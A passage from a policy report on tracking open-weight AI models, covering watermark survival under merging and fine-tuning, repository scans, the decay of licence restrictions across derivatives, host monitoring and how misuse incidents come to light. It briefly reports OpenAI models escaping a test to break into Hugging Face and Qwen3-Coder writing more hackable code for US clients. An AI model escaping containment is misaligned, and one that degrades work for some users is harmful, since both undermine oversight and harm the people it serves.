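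Merging has since become less of a problem. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated merges while training the watermark into the model. With one widely used merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, compared with the usual training. Fine-tuning still weakened the watermark considerably. Detection on the subject of the fine-tuning, such as mathematics or German, fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, and detection on other subjects fell to between 28% and 40%. A hospital that fine-tuned a watermarked model on patients' messages could therefore unintentionally lose most of the watermark in similar text.

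Someone who wants to remove a watermark can fine-tune the model, or paraphrase or translate its output. A watermark that survives in a scam email shows which model generated the email, but not who sent it.

### Scans of public repositories

Hosts and researchers can also search public code and applications for risky models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) searched for 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. It found 3,757 of them (22%) mentioned in code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects, and 657 (about 4%) in 1,239 Spaces, which are live applications on Hugging Face.

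Those lists are useful because they show whom to warn, which a download count can't do. The Spaces are more urgent because people may already be using them, whereas a mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. Only 136 of the flagged models had known derivatives, and those derivatives totaled 419. That could mean that few people build on vulnerable models, or that many who do don't say where their model came from.

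A scan covers only what people publish and label, so it will miss a bank's private fraud detector or a criminal's copy of a model. Public models often lack labels too. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the field meant for them.

### Whether use restrictions persist through derivatives

Some developers use licences that prohibit harmful uses of a model, such as surveillance or weapons development. But Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face used permissive open-source licences, which by definition can't restrict what a model is used for.

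In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the restrictions that do exist. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions in their licences and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. A program classified the licences. In a sample of 200 that people also checked, 96% of the licences it marked as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones.

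About 41% of the remaining visible evidence of a restriction disappeared with each step, a half-life of 1.31 steps. Fine-tuning a model automatically copies its abilities into the new version, but the new developer has to restate the licence terms by hand.

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of derivatives whose public records contained enough evidence to decide which terms applied. They define a "governance horizon" as the point where this share falls below 20%, which happens at the seventh step, where it is 9%. The problem starts well before this horizon, because the share was only 38% one step from the original, though it was sometimes above 50% between the second and fourth steps. For most direct derivatives, then, an auditor reading the public records couldn't tell whether the original restrictions still applied.

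A host could require better records. In simulations, a rule that derivatives inherit their parent's terms didn't move the horizon when the host enforced it for fewer than half of the unclear models. Many of those models had no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though individual simulations varied from 8 steps to more than 30. Part of this improvement comes from the simulation's assumption that models with no clear ancestor are restrictive, which completes the records but may be wrong.

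*Don't Trust the Label* found that licences designed to prohibit particular uses survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. The study covers one platform at one time, and a restriction may still bind people legally after it has disappeared from a model's page. Its disappearance matters more for honest integrators, who might respect the restriction if they knew about it, than for criminals, who would ignore a ban on fraud even if they read it.

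### Monitoring by hosts

A host that runs open-weight models for customers can monitor those customers much as the developer of a closed model would. It can look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, ask customers who they are, and close accounts. This is the closest substitute for the view of usage that the developer gave up by releasing the weights. Where a few hosts serve most integrators, it covers many integrators at once.

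Identity checks are difficult even for a large company serving its own models. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Checking that a customer is a real business is easier than checking nationality, but it doesn't show what the customer intends.

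Customers can also lie about their purpose, spread their requests over several accounts, or move to a less strict host. If every host became strict, they could download the weights and run the model themselves, provided they could afford the hardware. Monitoring by hosts therefore works best against people who lack the skill or money to do that.

Privacy also limits monitoring. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Customers who chose open weights for privacy may leave a host that advertises close monitoring for one that promises none.

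### How incidents have come to light

Incident reports could combine what all these parties know, but the system for collecting them is immature. Participants in CAISI's workshops weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues add that each public incident database has its own criteria, and that what gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and legal duties to do so cover only some of them. With an open-weight model, the person reporting also has to know which model the product uses and who modified it.

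In most known misuse cases where the method of discovery is clear, investigators identified the model from something the attackers left behind. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, whose code contained requests for a Qwen model on Hugging Face to write its commands. A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware and correctly identified the model it used, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from the name in its code. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, not part of a criminal attack.

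The evidence in the best-documented case from 2026 also depended on the attackers' carelessness. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, describes attacks by four groups between May and August. One group compromised at least 15 organisations, mainly targeting health care in Argentina. All four groups had left their AI systems publicly accessible on web servers, so CrowdStrike's researchers could see which models they used. A group that had secured its servers might have carried out the same attacks without anyone learning that it used a model.

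Two other reports name DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who targeted organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing tasks to AI. Neither finding proves that open weights were the cause, because an attacker can also use DeepSeek through the company's API. To judge what openness contributed, investigators would need to know how the attacker ran the model as well as which model it was.

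Researchers can also find faults by testing a model. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that researchers testing Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder found that it wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the task was an application for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. A contractor reading its own logs would probably have missed this, because it would have had no code written for other organisations to compare with its own.

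When OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could identify them because it had run the test they escaped from. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its testing infrastructure and added safeguards. One organisation could recognise the failure, find the cause and correct it. If someone had been running a downloaded model on a private server, Hugging Face might still not know which model attacked it.

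### Learning from failures across many deployments

Diffusion-first policies depend on this kind of learning. China's AI Plus policy calls for tolerance of failed trials, along with monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Tolerating failures makes sense if people notice them and correct the same fault elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one base model to sort 200 messages a day each, and one message in 100,000 triggers a dangerous error. The error happens about twice a day across all the hospitals, but each hospital sees it roughly once in 500 days and would probably attribute it to chance. If staff notice one error in ten, and report one in ten of those they notice, a regulator gets a report about every 50 days. If the regulator needs ten similar reports to recognise a pattern, that takes about 500 days, during which the error happens about 1,000 times.

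If the hospitals reported half of the errors they noticed, the regulator would have its ten reports in 100 days. If its privacy terms allowed it, a developer serving all 1,000 hospitals could be faster still, because it could search all their traffic for similar cases after the first report.

Monitoring could help a diffusion-first policy deal with accidents if integrators cooperate. They would need to record which base model and version each product uses, report errors to a shared body in a standard form, and give that body a contact address for warnings. None of this requires much skill or money, but operators would still have to install any fix. China's manufacturing programme would be a good place to try this monitoring, since its many industrial agents would share a few base models and produce comparable reports.

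Reporting of this kind does little about deliberate misuse, because people don't report their own fraud. Information about it has to come from victims, hosts and investigators, who may see the damage without finding out which model was used.

### What an absence of reported harm shows

Open-weight models have caused few known disasters, but how much this shows about their safety depends on how likely an incident is to become public. Suppose each serious misuse of an open-weight model has a 5% chance of becoming public with the model correctly named. After 20 such incidents, there would still be a 36% chance that the public had heard of none. After 60, the chance would be about 5%. At that rate, the absence of known incidents would be good evidence that there had not been hundreds, but weak evidence that there had not been a dozen.

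The chance of discovery also varies with the type of harm. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals would be obvious within hours, so the lack of reports is evidence that none has happened, even though investigators might never identify the model behind such an attack. A slightly more convincing scam email, or a patient's message ranked too low, leaves almost no trace. Researchers have found few cases of harm from modified models, which is reassuring about large, visible disasters but is only weak evidence against small, frequent harms.

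Harm that does come to light can make releasing weights look more dangerous than it is. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly used versions of Claude, a closed model, but also used DeepSeek's models. They might have done much the same damage if DeepSeek had never published any weights.
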